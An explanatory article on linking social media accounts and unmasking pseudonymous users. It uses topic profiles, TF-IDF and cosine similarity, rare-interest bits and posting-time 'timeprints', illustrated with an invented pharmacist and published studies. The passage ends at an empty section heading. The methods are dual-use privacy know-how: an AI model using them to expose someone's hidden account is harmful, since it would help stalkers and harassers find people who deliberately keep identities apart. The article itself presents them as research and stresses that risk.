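# Linking social media accounts by topic, emotional tone and posting time

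## Account linkage, pseudonyms and how a match is scored

Account linkage is the task of deciding whether two online accounts belong to the same person. Computer scientists also call it user identity linkage or profile matching. *User Identity Linkage on Social Networks* (Senette, Siino and Tesconi, 2024) cites a worldwide average of 7.2 social media accounts per internet user aged 16 to 64. Companies link accounts to build fuller customer profiles, and investigators link them to trace malicious accounts and disinformation campaigns. The same methods can expose a person who deliberately keeps two accounts separate.

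Nora, an invented example, is a hospital pharmacist. On a microblogging site she posts under her own name, with a photograph, her employer and a public list of the colleagues she follows. Anyone can read her posts about drug shortages, cycling and the local football club, and see when she wrote each one. On a discussion forum she uses a made-up name and gives no photograph, location or list of friends. She writes about cycling there too, and writes at length about her divorce and the hospital's management. The forum account is pseudonymous because it has a lasting name that other members come to know but that does not reveal her legal identity.

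An observer can compare the two accounts only by their text and time stamps. Software can estimate from the text what Nora writes about and what feelings she expresses. It can also use the time stamps to compute a timeprint, a numerical summary of when an account posts, such as the share of its posts in each hour.

A forum member who wonders who writes Nora's pseudonymous posts starts from the account and looks for the real person, which is called re-identification or, in many papers, deanonymisation. A stalker who already knows Nora does the reverse and looks for her hidden account. If Nora kept a second pseudonym on a third site, someone could also link her two pseudonymous accounts without learning who she is. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) treat these as separate tasks because the threats and the technical difficulties differ.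 Linking two pseudonyms can still harm their owner, because it combines everything she has revealed under either name.

Linkage also differs from guessing facts about a writer. Beigi and Liu (2018), in *Privacy in Social Media*, call linkage identity disclosure and guessing facts attribute disclosure. Working out that the forum posts come from a hospital worker in her forties would be attribute disclosure, which doesn't identify the writer but does shorten the list of people she could be.

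### From posts to a match

Most published methods follow similar steps. The researcher picks an account to match, called the query account, and a set of accounts to search, called the candidate pool. They collect the posts from all these accounts and compute features for each account, which are measurable properties such as how often each word occurs or what share of posts is made after 10 p.m. Newer methods often replace hand-picked features with an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes so that similar accounts get similar numbers. Senette and colleagues report that embeddings generally match accounts better, while hand-picked features are easier to interpret.

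The program then scores each candidate's similarity to the query account and ranks the candidates by score. Finally, it either reports the top candidate as the match or abstains. Abstaining matters because some candidate always ranks first, even when the query account's owner has no account in the pool.

Usernames, photographs and friend lists seem the obvious features to use. According to *On the Reliability of Profile Matching Across Large Online Social Networks* (2015), an attribute must be available on both sites, consistent across one person's accounts, hard for someone else to fake, and distinctive enough to single out one account. The paper shows that the largest share of true matches a method can find through an attribute is its availability multiplied by its consistency. If 60% of people state their location on both sites and 80% of those state the same one, a matcher that relies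 on location finds at most 48% of the pairs. It can't match Nora's accounts, because her forum account gives no location.

In *Digital Stylometry*, Vosoughi, Zhou and Roy (2016) matched the Twitter and Facebook accounts of 5,612 people without using names, birthdays or locations, reasoning that people omit, misstate or lie about such details. They also cite earlier work suggesting that close to 20% of the Twitter and Facebook accounts that share a screen name belong to different people.

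Text and time stamps are readily available because every post has them, and they are probably tedious to fake over hundreds of posts. They are less consistent across accounts, because people use different sites for different purposes. Any single clue is also less distinctive, since thousands of people write about cycling at ten in the evening. Behavioural methods therefore depend on combining many weak clues.

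### Measuring success

To test a method, researchers need ground truth, meaning pairs of accounts already known to share an owner. They usually get these pairs in one of two ways. Some find people who publicly link their own accounts, then hide those links from the program. Others split one account's posts into two parts and treat the parts as separate accounts.

The example below is invented. A program searches a pool of five named accounts for the owners of five pseudonymous accounts, including Nora's. Each pseudonymous account has one true match in the pool.

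| Query account | Score of top candidate | Is the top candidate right? | Rank of the true match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora's | 0.91 | yes | 1 |
| B | 0.83 | no | 2 |
| C | 0.74 | yes | 1 |
| D | 0.58 | yes | 1 |
| E | 0.49 | no | 5 |

Top-1 accuracy is the share of query accounts whose true match ranks first, here three of five, or 60%. Average rank, the mean of the last column, is 2. Random guessing would give a top-1 accuracy of 20% and an average rank of 3.

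The two measures can rank methods differently. One of the vocabulary comparisons Vosoughi and colleagues tried put the true match first for 8% of users, with an average rank of 2,029 among 5,612 candidates. Another put it first for only 6% but had a better average rank, 1,498. Both beat chance, which would give a top-1 accuracy of about 0.02% and an average rank of about 2,806 in a pool of that size.

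Neither measure allows for abstention. Precision and recall do. Precision is the share of the asserted matches that are correct, and recall is the share of the existing matches that the method finds:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

If the program asserts a match only when the top score exceeds 0.70, it names an owner for Nora's account and for B and C. Two of the three answers are right, so precision is 67%, and the program finds two of the five existing matches, so recall is 40%. The wrong answer for B counts as both a false positive and a missed match. With the threshold at 0.90, the program asserts only Nora's match, so precision rises to 100% and recall drops to 20%. If it never abstains, precision and recall both equal the top-1 accuracy of 60%.

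The best threshold depends on the use. Someone who plans to confront or sue an account's owner needs high precision, and a method that identifies only one person in five, but with near certainty, is still dangerous to the people it identifies. Lermen and colleagues therefore report recall at a fixed precision, such as 90% or 99%.

The 2015 reliability paper also gives a ceiling on precision for a matcher that uses profile attributes:

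precision ≤ recall / (recall + 1 − D)

D ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how well the attribute singles out one account, allowing for imitators. If recall is 48%, as in the location example, and D is 0.9, precision is at most 83%.

Plain accuracy over all pairs is not very informative because most pairs do not match. The five-by-five example contains 25 pairs, of which 20 do not match, so a program that always answered "different people" would be right 80% of the time. With 5,612 accounts on each side, the same program would be right 99.98% of the time. The example also has a match rate, the share of query accounts with a true match in the pool, of 100%. Precision tends to fall when that rate is lower.

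### Bulletin boards and film ratings

A few facts about a person can together identify them, even if none of the facts is unique. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, trace this statistical idea to work in the 1950s and 1960s on linking official records. About 33 bits of information are enough to single out one person in the world's population.

Novak, Raghavan and Tomkins (2004), in *Anti-Aliasing on the Web*, applied the idea to ordinary posts on CourtTV's message boards, where people posted often and commonly had several pseudonyms. From one board they took 100 accounts with at least 100 posts each and split each account at random into two sets of 50 posts, averaging about 3,000 words per set. They removed signatures and quoted text. The program had to match each of the 200 sets to its other half among the remaining 199.

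They tried words, misspellings, punctuation and emoticons as features, and words were clearly the best. Their preferred score was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution predicts another:

D(a‖b) = Σ p_a(i) · log( p_a(i) / p_b(i) )

Here p_a(i) is the share of account a's text that consists of word i, and a low value of the measure means that account b's vocabulary predicts account a's text well. If a uses an unusual word that b never uses, p_b(i) is zero and the measure fails. Novak and colleagues therefore blended each account's word frequencies with those of the whole board. To their surprise, the best blend was 98% board and 2% account. When the board's share was smaller, a few rare words dominated the measure.

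With this score, the true other half ranked first 88% of the time, and sometimes more than 95% of the time when each set had 100 or more posts. In 2000, Rao and Rohatgi had correctly merged almost 60% of 117 users' split accounts and concluded that people with fewer than 6,500 words online were safe. Novak and colleagues matched accounts more accurately with less than half that much text.

The test was easy, though, because both halves came from the same board and often, presumably, from the same conversations. When the researchers mixed topics, one person's posts on different subjects tended not to be grouped together, and the researchers had to discount words specific to one board. They also ran the program on 400 real accounts without knowing which ones belonged to the same person. It proposed 58 groups of two or more accounts. Seven groups were obvious from the account names. The researchers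 checked 12 others by reading the posts, and judged nine correct and two wrong but could not decide on one. They could not establish how many aliases the program had missed. The program also tended to merge people who focused on the same side topic, such as two users who answered technical questions about the board's software.

In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) used film ratings for a cleaner test of how much an outsider would need to know about someone to find that person's record. In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, had published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It removed the names but left the dates of the ratings.

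Their program compares the few ratings the outsider knows with every record. For each known film it measures how close the rating and the date are, and it multiplies the result by a weight:

weight of a film = 1 / log(number of subscribers who rated it)

So a film that 100 people rated counts two and a half times as much as one that 100,000 people rated. The program adds up the points for each record and returns no match if the gap between the best score and the runner-up is no more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. To test that rule, the researchers deleted the target's record and ran the search again, and the program reported with high probability that the record was missing.

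Eight film ratings were enough to single out 99% of records, even when two were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68% of records, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough. This works because the data are sparse, meaning that most subscribers have nobody else in the dataset who watched even a roughly similar set of films.

Those figures come from simulations that drew the outsider's knowledge from the Netflix records themselves. The test across two sites covered only a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people rate films publicly, and found a match for two of them. The best records for those two scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the runner-up, while for nearly all the other users the gap was at most 2. One match rested mainly on ratings and the other mainly on dates. Narayanan and Shmatikov had no ground truth to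 confirm either match, and they called the result a proof of concept that does not show what share of IMDb users someone could find. They also stressed that a link is hard to undo. Once a viewing history is tied to a real name, any new pseudonym that reveals part of the same history leads back to that name.

### Practical obscurity

For many years, these results had little effect on ordinary pseudonymous accounts. The Netflix attack needed structured data, and Nora's forum posts are free text. An investigator could read all her posts and compare them with hundreds of named accounts, but few targets justify that much work. Privacy that depends on the effort of finding and combining scattered public information is called practical obscurity. The term comes from American law, where the Supreme Court set out the idea in a 1989 case about criminal records.

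Hartzog and Stutzman (2013), in *The Case for Online Obscurity*, call information obscure online if it lacks at least one of four things: visibility to search engines, unprotected access, identification of the person, and clarity to an outsider. Search engines index Nora's forum posts, no password protects them and anyone can understand them, so they are obscure only because they don't name her, and her privacy depends entirely on that. Stanford CIS (2013), the law school's Center for Internet and Society, acknowledges that obscurity deters people by making a search take effort and will not stop a competent and determined searcher.

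*Trilateral Large-Scale OSN Account Linkability Study* (2015), which linked accounts across Yelp, Twitter and Flickr by writing style, notes that many users expect their accounts on different sites to stay unlinkable, perhaps because the sites serve different purposes. Lermen and colleagues argue that this expectation is out of date, because language models can now do the reading and comparing that used to take an investigator hours.

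## Matching accounts by topic

A topic profile lists the subjects an account posts about and how much of its text goes to each. Nora's forum account would score high on cycling, divorce and hospital management, and her named account on cycling, drug shortages and football. The two profiles overlap on cycling and, more loosely, on hospital work. How strongly that overlap suggests the accounts belong to the same person depends on how the program defines a topic and how many other people post about the same subjects.

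### From posts to topics

The simplest profile counts every word a person writes, including place names and odd spellings that hardly anyone else uses. It ignores word order and meaning, so it treats "bike" and "bicycle" as unrelated, and "bank" as the same word whether it refers to a river bank or a savings bank. It also mixes words that reflect a subject with words such as "the" and "really", which appear in posts on any subject.

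A program can narrow the count to nouns and noun phrases, which usually name what a sentence is about. Islam (2017), in *A Temporal Psycholinguistics Approach to Identity Resolution of Social Media Users*, did this with a standard language-processing library and then removed by hand the nouns that could not be topics. Each remaining topic gets a share:

share of topic t in account a = mentions of t in a / mentions of all topics in a

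Such a list is short and easy to check, but it misses any subject the writer never names, such as cycling in a post about sore legs after 80 miles into a headwind.

A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur together in the posts, such as "saddle", "puncture" and "headwind". It describes each account as a mixture of these groups, or topics, perhaps 30% cycling and 20% hospital work. Two accounts can then match even if they have few words in common, but some detail is lost. A model with a hundred topics will probably put racing, commuting and touring under one topic, which is too broad to identify any one person.

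Embeddings also match on meaning, because a model trained on a large amount of text gives "my bike" and "two wheels" similar numbers. But the numbers have no labels, so it is hard to tell whether two accounts are close because of their subject, their tone or their phrasing. Averaging hundreds of posts into one list of numbers can also hide an unusual interest that comes up only three times. Senette and colleagues note that embeddings can be added to a model that otherwise uses hand-picked features.

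### Topic and style

Researchers in stylometry, the identification of authors by how they write, usually treat topic as a source of error. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a political essayist also wrote an anonymous novel. A program that has learned to associate the essayist with "tariff" and "parliament" will reject the novel because of its subject, and may attribute anyone else's essay on tariffs to the essayist. Researchers therefore prefer features that change little from subject to subject, such as punctuation, the order of parts of speech, and function words like "of", "but" and "which". They also distrust tests in which each author sticks to one subject, because a program can score well by recognizing the subjects instead of the writing styles.

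Someone who wants to link accounts has no reason to be so strict. If Nora's bicycle identifies her, the match is as good as one based on her commas. A single post can reveal an unusual interest, while a punctuation habit shows up only over a lot of text. But strangers share interests too, and a program that relies on topic will confuse people with the same hobby, as Novak and colleagues' program sometimes did.

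Topic and style are hard to separate in practice. "Cycling" and "biking" name the same topic, and the choice between them is a matter of style. Hashtags are also hard to classify. Almishari, Oguz and Tsudik left them out of their *Trilateral Large-Scale OSN Account Linkability Study* because the people who use a hashtag generally did not coin it, though they acknowledged that hashtags help to reveal interests. They cite an earlier Twitter study in which adding hashtags to style features improved the matching.

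### Why rare interests count for more

Information theory measures how much a fact narrows a search in bits, and each bit halves the number of candidates. If P is the share of accounts in which a topic appears, finding the topic is worth

bits = −log₂ P

Suppose that Nora rides a recumbent, a bicycle with a reclined seat, and mentions it in both accounts. Suppose also that in a pool of a million accounts, one in 5 mentions cycling and one in 5,000 mentions recumbents. Cycling provides about 2.3 bits of identifying information and leaves 200,000 candidates. Recumbents provide about 12.3 bits and leave 200. Singling out one account in a million takes about 20 bits, so the recumbent alone provides more than half of the information needed. It would take about nine unrelated interests as common as cycling to provide all of it.

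The usual way to build rarity into a matching score is TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. In a common version, each term t in account a gets the weight

weight(t, a) = (occurrences of t in a / all words in a) × log(N / n_t)

where N is the number of accounts in the pool and n_t is the number in which the term appears. The first factor is large for terms that this person uses often, and the second is large for terms that few people use. With logarithms to base 2, the second factor is the number of bits just calculated. A word that appears in every account, as "the" almost certainly does, gets log(1), which is zero, and drops out. Narayanan and Shmatikov's weights for rarely rated films follow the same idea.

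Each account is now a list of weights, one for every term. Cosine similarity compares two such lists, A and B:

cosine(A, B) = Σ AᵢBᵢ / ( √(Σ Aᵢ²) × √(Σ Bᵢ²) )

The result is 0 if the accounts share no weighted terms and 1 if they use the same weighted terms in the same proportions. The formula divides by the length of each list, so it can compare an account of 50 posts with one of 10,000.

The next example, also invented, uses only two terms. It compares Nora's forum account with her named account and with that of a stranger who writes about ordinary cycling.

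| Account | "cycling" per 1,000 words | "recumbent" per 1,000 words | Cosine with forum account, raw counts | Cosine with forum account, TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora's forum account | 10 | 4 | | |
| Nora's named account | 3 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Stranger's account | 12 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.43 |

The stranger is the better match on raw counts because both accounts use "cycling" a lot. TF-IDF reverses the order. It also did better in a test on real Twitter and Facebook accounts by Vosoughi and colleagues, where TF-IDF with cosine similarity reached a top-1 accuracy of 21%, against 8% for the Kullback–Leibler comparison of word frequencies.

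However, rarity weighting gives an enormous weight to a typing error that happens to occur in two accounts, although the error doesn't reflect either owner's interests. Novak and colleagues blended in the whole board's vocabulary for a similar reason.

### Why the bits of related topics do not add up

It is tempting to add 2.3 and 12.3 and credit Nora's two cycling topics with 14.6 bits. That would be correct only if the topics were unrelated. Nearly everyone who writes about recumbents also writes about cycling, so once the program has found the recumbent, "cycling" adds almost nothing and the total stays near 12.3. The general rule is

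bits(x and y) = −log₂ P(x) − log₂ P(y | x)

where P(y | x) is the share of accounts with topic y among those that already have topic x.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, explains the rule with birthdays. Learning that someone is a Capricorn gives 3.58 bits of information on its own, but none if the birthday is already known to be 2 January. If only the month is known, and it is December, it gives 1.63 bits, because 10 of the month's 31 days fall under Capricorn.

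Hospital work probably has little to do with recumbents, so if it comes up in one account in 200, it adds about 7.6 bits and brings Nora's total to 19.9. On average, about one account in a million would have both topics by chance. That average doesn't guarantee that Nora's is the only such account, and the estimate would be wrong if her hospital has a recumbent club.

TF-IDF with cosine similarity does not account for any of this. It treats "saddle", "puncture" and "recumbent" as separate evidence, so when it compares two keen cyclists, it counts their one shared interest several times. *Understanding the Interaction between Interests, Conversations and Friendships in Facebook* (2012) found similar overlaps when it compared people's interests with the topics they wrote about or followed. Every interest except camping was positively correlated with more than one topic.

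In *Unique on Facebook*, González-Cabañas, Cuevas and colleagues (2021) studied how many interests it takes to single out one Facebook user. They collected the advertising interests that Facebook had assigned to 2,390 users of their browser extension, then used Facebook's advertising system to look up how many of 1.5 billion people shared each combination of up to 25 interests. They estimated that a user's 4 rarest interests, or 22 chosen at random, would identify that user with 90% probability.

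If interests were unrelated, each additional random interest would on average divide the audience by the same factor. The curve that González-Cabañas and colleagues fitted to their data flattens instead:

log(audience size) = B − A × log(n + 1)

Here n is the number of interests, and A and B are constants estimated from the data. On this curve, going from 1 interest to 3 shrinks the audience by the same factor as going from 3 to 7, or from 7 to 15. To check the estimates, the researchers aimed ads at three members of their own team. Of the nine campaigns that used 18 or more random interests, eight reached only the intended person. But Facebook had inferred these interests from activity on and off its site. An outsider who can only read someone's posts would usually know fewer of them.

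A different kind of fact can help identify a user more than another related interest. *Analysis and implementation of nanotargeting on LinkedIn based on publicly available non-PII* (2023) found that at least 24 professional skills were needed to make a LinkedIn user unique with 75% probability. Adding the user's location roughly halved the number of randomly chosen skills needed. People in the same profession tend to have similar skills but live in many different places.

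### Matching people from part of their timelines

In *Privacy Leakage through Innocent Content Sharing in Online Social Networks*, Han Veiga and Eickhoff (2016) tested how much text it takes to match accounts. They collected 1.1 million tweets, 18,000 Instagram posts and 99,000 check-ins from 618 people who used Twitter, Instagram and Foursquare, an app on which people check in at restaurants and other places.

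For each person they built a profile from between 50 and 1,000 known posts, using single words weighted by TF-IDF. They then gave the program between 1 and 20 posts by an unnamed member of the group, with all mentions of other users removed, and the program picked the most likely author. It scored each candidate by multiplying the probabilities of the words:

P(posts | candidate) ∝ Π P(word | candidate's profile)

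The table gives the top-1 accuracy for profiles built from 500 tweets, which is 20% of an average Twitter timeline according to the paper. A random guess would be right 0.16% of the time.

| Source of the unnamed posts | 1 post | 5 posts | 15 posts | 20 posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 20% | 49% | 73% | 78% |
| Foursquare | 36% | 62% | 68% | 69% |
| Instagram | 21% | 41% | 58% | 62% |

The paper's headline figure of 78% comes from the top row, where the program matched tweets with other tweets. Across platforms, the best results were 69% for Foursquare posts and 64.5% for Instagram posts. The Instagram figure came from a profile that combined tweets with check-ins.

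Accuracy depended heavily on the number of unnamed tweets, as each row of the table shows, but very little on the size of the profile. With 20 unnamed tweets, accuracy rose only from 74% with 50 known tweets per person to 78% with 1,000. In this test, people who had deleted nine-tenths of the posts under their own names would have gained very little protection.

The test was easier than Nora's case would be, because Han Veiga and Eickhoff chose people who cross-post, or publish the same content on several sites. Foursquare users can send their check-ins to Twitter, so some matches may rest on near-copies of a single message. That may be why one check-in identified its author 36% of the time, compared with 21% for one Instagram post. Every set of unnamed posts also had its author among the 618, so the program never had to leave a set unmatched.

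The program's only features are single words, which reflect both topic and style. Han Veiga and Eickhoff left unusual words and word endings unchanged to preserve the way people write, so slang and spelling could contribute to the matches. But TF-IDF gives little weight to function words, so the matches probably depended more on topic, including place names, than on style.

### Matching across Yelp, Twitter and Flickr

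Almishari, Oguz and Tsudik used 12 separate features, so their results show more clearly what topic and style each contribute. They studied three sites with very different uses: Yelp for reviews of restaurants and other businesses, Twitter for short messages about anything, and Flickr for photographs with captions. Their ground truth came from an earlier project that had run 10 million email addresses through the sites' friend-finding tools to see which accounts shared an address.

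The researchers removed retweets, web addresses, mentions of other users and non-English posts, then dropped everyone with fewer than 1,000 words remaining. This left 153 matching pairs of accounts between Yelp and Twitter, 299 between Twitter and Flickr, and 55 between Yelp and Flickr. They added randomly chosen accounts to each pool until it held between 100 and 100,000 candidates. Every query account had a true match in the pool.

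The program compared accounts using the chi-square distance, a measure of how far apart two sets of frequencies are. The table gives the top-1 accuracy of some features used alone, with 1,000 candidates. "Yelp to Twitter" means the query account was on Yelp and the candidates were on Twitter.

| Feature | Mainly captures | Yelp to Twitter | Twitter to Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | topic | 39% | 9% |
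| Function words | style | 50% | 3% |
| Pairs of parts of speech | style | 27% | 3% |
| Punctuation marks | style | 1% | 0% |
| Three-letter sequences | both | 55% | 7% |
| Four-letter sequences | both | 53% | 10% |

Letter sequences capture both topic and style, since "cycl" suggests a subject and "ise" a British spelling. They were the best single type of feature for matching accounts both from Yelp to Twitter and from Twitter to Yelp. From Yelp to Twitter, function words alone did better than the whole vocabulary. Topic probably hindered matching there, because a person's restaurant reviews share little subject matter with their tweets. From Twitter to Yelp, the whole vocabulary did better than function words, although neither did well.

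Combining the best features in one comparison barely helped, and accuracy reached only 59% from Yelp to Twitter and 11% from Twitter to Yelp. Almishari, Oguz and Tsudik got much better results by using the features one at a time. Their program ranks all the candidates on one feature, discards the lower-ranked half, and repeats the process on the rest with another feature. With 1,000 candidates, this raised accuracy to 88% from Yelp to Twitter and 63% from Twitter to Yelp. The program used the features in random order, and the figures are averages over ten runs. A better order might raise accuracy further, because a weak feature used early can eliminate the true match.

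Larger pools made the task harder, though not equally in all directions:

| Direction | 1,000 candidates | 10,000 candidates | 100,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr to Twitter | 94% | 86% | 54% |
| Yelp to Twitter | 88% | 77% | 18% |
| Twitter to Yelp | 63% | 45% | |
| Yelp to Flickr | 66% | 29% | |

Only Twitter had enough accounts for the largest pool. Memory limits forced the researchers to leave out four-letter sequences for that pool, which may explain part of the drop.

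These figures apply to people who write a lot. Before the cleaning there were 1,889 matching pairs between Yelp and Twitter and 13,629 between Twitter and Flickr, and Almishari, Oguz and Tsudik kept 8% and 2% of them. This selection also complicates their comparison with earlier work on the same data. Goga and colleagues had used word frequencies to match 9% of Yelp accounts to Twitter among 75,747 candidates. The newer method matched 36% among 70,000, but some of that gain must come from leaving out people with little text.

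### Where topic matching breaks down

Almishari, Oguz and Tsudik found Twitter easier to match to than Yelp, although they had expected Yelp to be the easiest site because its reviews are long and resemble ordinary writing. They suggest this is because tweets can be about anything and so give a fuller picture of the writer, whereas Yelp reviews are mostly about restaurants and hotels. Flickr was the hardest, perhaps because captions tend to state general facts about a photograph. Keeping each account to one purpose, as many people do without thinking of privacy, leaves few shared topics to match. If Nora had not written about cycling on the forum, the hospital would be the only topic connecting her accounts.

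People's interests also change. Nora had no reason to write about divorce five years ago, and she might sell the recumbent next spring. If her named account went quiet before she joined the forum, the two profiles would describe her at different times of her life. This problem doesn't appear in tests that split one account at random, as Novak and colleagues did, because both halves cover the same period. Islam compared topics within short overlapping periods, which each contain less text, and got somewhat better results than with whole histories, though on only 50 pairs of accounts.

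News has the opposite effect and makes strangers look alike. When a storm hits or a team wins a final, thousands of people use the same names on the same day. These bursts are regular enough that Dewdney, in a thesis on finding breaking news in social media, proposes detecting new stories by comparing the daily frequencies of nouns and names with their expected levels. In account linkage, the bursts cause false matches. A program that learned its rarity weights before the storm will treat the storm's name as a very rare word and give two strangers a high score for mentioning it. Comparing accounts within short periods helps with drift but can make this problem worse, because both people may write mostly about the news for a few days.

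Finally, many accounts have too few posts for these methods to work. In *Are 140 Characters Enough?*, Almishari, Kaafar and colleagues (2014) found tweets by the same author easy to link even among a large number of users, but they limit the claim to "relatively active tweeters". In Han Veiga and Eickhoff's test, a single tweet led to its author only about one time in five. It is also hard to draw conclusions from the topics missing from a short history. If Nora had written only a dozen forum posts, all about her divorce, the lack of any mention of bicycles would hardly count against a match.

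## Matching accounts by posting time

Topic matching fails when two accounts share no topics. If Nora wrote only about her divorce on the forum and only about football under her own name, an observer could still see when she wrote each post.

Posting times provide three kinds of evidence. Rhythm is how an account's posts are spread over the day and week, and it mostly reflects when the owner sleeps and works. Gaps are the times between consecutive posts, and they reflect whether the owner posts in bursts or one message at a time. Synchrony means that two accounts are active, or write about the same subject, in the same period, such as an afternoon or a week. It reflects events in the owner's life, like a holiday or an illness. Two accounts can match on one kind of evidence and differ on another, as when strangers share a rhythm but have quite different gaps, or when accounts with different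 rhythms fall silent in the same fortnight.

### Daily and weekly rhythm

The simplest timeprint divides the day into periods and records the share of posts in each. In this invented example, A is Nora's named account, B is her forum account, and C belongs to a stranger who works irregular hours.

| Account | Night | Morning | Afternoon | Evening | Distance from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.40 | |
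| B | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The last column is half the sum of the absolute differences between two timeprints:

distance(A, B) = ½ × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

For A and B the differences are 0.05, 0.05, 0 and 0, so the distance is 0.05. For A and C the differences are 0.35, 0.40, 0.05 and 0, so the distance is 0.40. That means 5% of A's posts would have to move to another part of the day for A's timeprint to match B's, and 40% for it to match C's.

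This counts against C, but it does little to show that A and B belong to the same person. Nora posts before work and after dinner, as do many people with day jobs. There are also few timeprints to go around, only 286 if each of the four periods' shares is rounded to a tenth. If 100,000 accounts were spread evenly over them, each timeprint would fit about 350 accounts. But few people post mainly in the middle of the night, so a common timeprint like Nora's would probably fit thousands.

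Finer divisions help because hourly shares separate someone who posts at seven in the morning from someone who posts at ten, and daily shares separate people who post at work from people who post at weekends. Some neural models take the time stamps themselves as input. But the finer the division, the fewer posts fall into each part. If Nora's true morning share is 0.45, a sample of 20 posts will often give anything from 0.34 to 0.56 by chance, and the difference between A and B would be uninformative. With 500 posts, the same range is about 0.43 to 0.47. Even this range is too narrow, because the calculation treats every post as independent, and 20 posts from a single evening's argument provide little more information about someone's habits than one post does.

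### Timeprints on an Irish forum

The researchers who proposed timeprints tested them on boards.ie, an Irish discussion forum, using the 4,000 people who posted most there in 2007. Each timeprint had 51 numbers: the share of posts in each hour of the day, each four-hour period, each day of the week and each month, plus the shares on weekdays and at weekends.

The researchers had no list of members with several accounts, so they split each person's posts at random into two artificial accounts. For each account in one set, a program ranked all the accounts in the other set by the cosine similarity of their posting times. They repeated the test with writing style, and then with style and timing together. The table gives the top-1 accuracy.

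| Candidate pool | Timing | Style | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 98.2% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 89.6% | 71.4% | 93.0% |
| 4,000 | 70.6% | 44.6% | 75.4% |

Matching by posting time worked better than matching by style, and the gap was wider in the larger pools. The researchers added the most active people first, so the larger pools also contained less active people, which explains some of the decline in every column.

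In another experiment, they trained classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples, to recognize up to 1,000 people. They split each person's posts into five accounts in two ways. The random split assigned each post by chance, and the sequential split assigned posts to the five accounts in rotation. The better classifier picked the right person among 1,000 more than 90% of the time with either split. Among 200 people, it made no errors on the sequential split. That split was easier because it gave all five of a person's accounts nearly the same share of posts in each month.

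The researchers regarded the sequential split as an upper bound on accuracy and the random split as a lower bound. The lower bound is probably too high, because the random split, like Novak and colleagues', spreads a person's accounts over the same period, so a busy March or a quiet August appears in all of them. The researchers expected accuracy to fall for accounts from different periods. They also measured how much each feature helped to tell people apart. The four-hour periods helped most, followed by the division between weekdays and weekends, so months were not the main source of the result. Single hours helped least, perhaps because each one contained so few posts.

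The method also needed a lot of posts. With 200 people and 100 posts per person, which left 20 for each artificial account, both classifiers were right less than 20% of the time. With 500 posts per person, the better classifier was right more than 80% of the time, and with about 800, more than 95%.

The researchers ran all these tests within one forum. They expected one person's timeprints to be quite different across platforms but still correlated. They did not test this, but Vosoughi and colleagues did, using Twitter and Facebook.

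*A Light in the Dark Web* (Arabnezhad, la Morgia and colleagues, 2020) linked accounts on separate sites using daily activity together with writing style. People reach dark-web sites through anonymity software such as Tor, and they expect strong protection of their identities. The researchers first linked aliases on two dark-web forums, then linked dark-web aliases to accounts on ordinary forums. Because there were so many possible pairs, their program first narrowed the candidates to a small set and then chose among those. Precision ranged from 87% to 94%, with recall around 80%. At 90% precision and 80% recall, a program would find 80 of every 100 true pairs and wrongly link about nine others. These figures are for style and timing together, so they do not show how well daily activity would work alone.

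### Time zones and working hours

A timeprint that fits thousands of people can still suggest roughly where its owner lives. *Time Zone*, a guide to the method from the technical publisher O'Reilly, starts from the fact that relatively few people use their home computers between midnight and 7 a.m. If an account is regularly quiet from 04:00 to 11:00 UTC, the international reference time, its owner could live four hours behind UTC, in La Paz or, in summer, Toronto, where those hours run from midnight to 7 a.m. The owner could also be a bartender in Accra who goes to bed at 4 a.m. O'Reilly recommends the method mainly for ruling out parts of the world.

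Posting times locate groups better than individuals, because night owls and early risers tend to average out. In *Time-Zone Geolocation of Crowds in the Dark Web*, La Morgia and Mei estimated where a forum's users lived as a group by combining the times of all their posts into one profile and comparing it with the profiles of users from known regions on ordinary websites. They checked the method on sites where they knew the users' origins, then applied it to three anonymous dark-web forums. They did not try to locate individual members.

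Work also affects when people post, usually by concentrating their posts in certain hours on weekdays. In *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested whether this pattern carries over from one platform to another. They studied accounts that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization, ran under false identities. Their models used only the time of each action and whether it was a post, a reply or a repost. They trained the models on the agency's Twitter accounts, then tried to tell 96 of its Reddit accounts from 161 ordinary ones that were about equally active.

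Using only the hour of posting, the better of two classifiers reached an AUC of 0.92, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen agency account above a randomly chosen ordinary account 92% of the time. The agency's accounts posted mostly during Moscow office hours on both sites. The best text-based model reached only 0.81 because the accounts changed what they wrote about to suit each site.

But different employers can keep similar office hours. A classifier that Tian and Rizoiu trained on an Iranian operation, whose working day overlaps with Moscow's, reached 0.88 on the same Russian accounts. Ordinary people with regular weeks also set off false alarms. The ordinary Reddit accounts that one model wrongly flagged typically posted four times as much on a weekday as on a weekend day, while the other ordinary accounts posted about equally on both. The alarm threshold also did not carry over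 between sites, since one that flagged 5% of ordinary Reddit accounts flagged 99% of ordinary Twitter accounts.

The method also gave no sign of working for individual accounts. Tian and Rizoiu had six usable pairs of Twitter and Reddit accounts with identical usernames. When they ranked 96 candidates by timing and type of action, the accounts with matching usernames had a median rank of 63.5, somewhat worse than the roughly 48.5 expected from guessing. The test was small and probably hard, since the candidates were apparently all agency accounts and so kept similar hours. Different employees may also have run accounts with the same username. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a posting rhythm that distinguishes a group will also distinguish its members.

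### Gaps between posts

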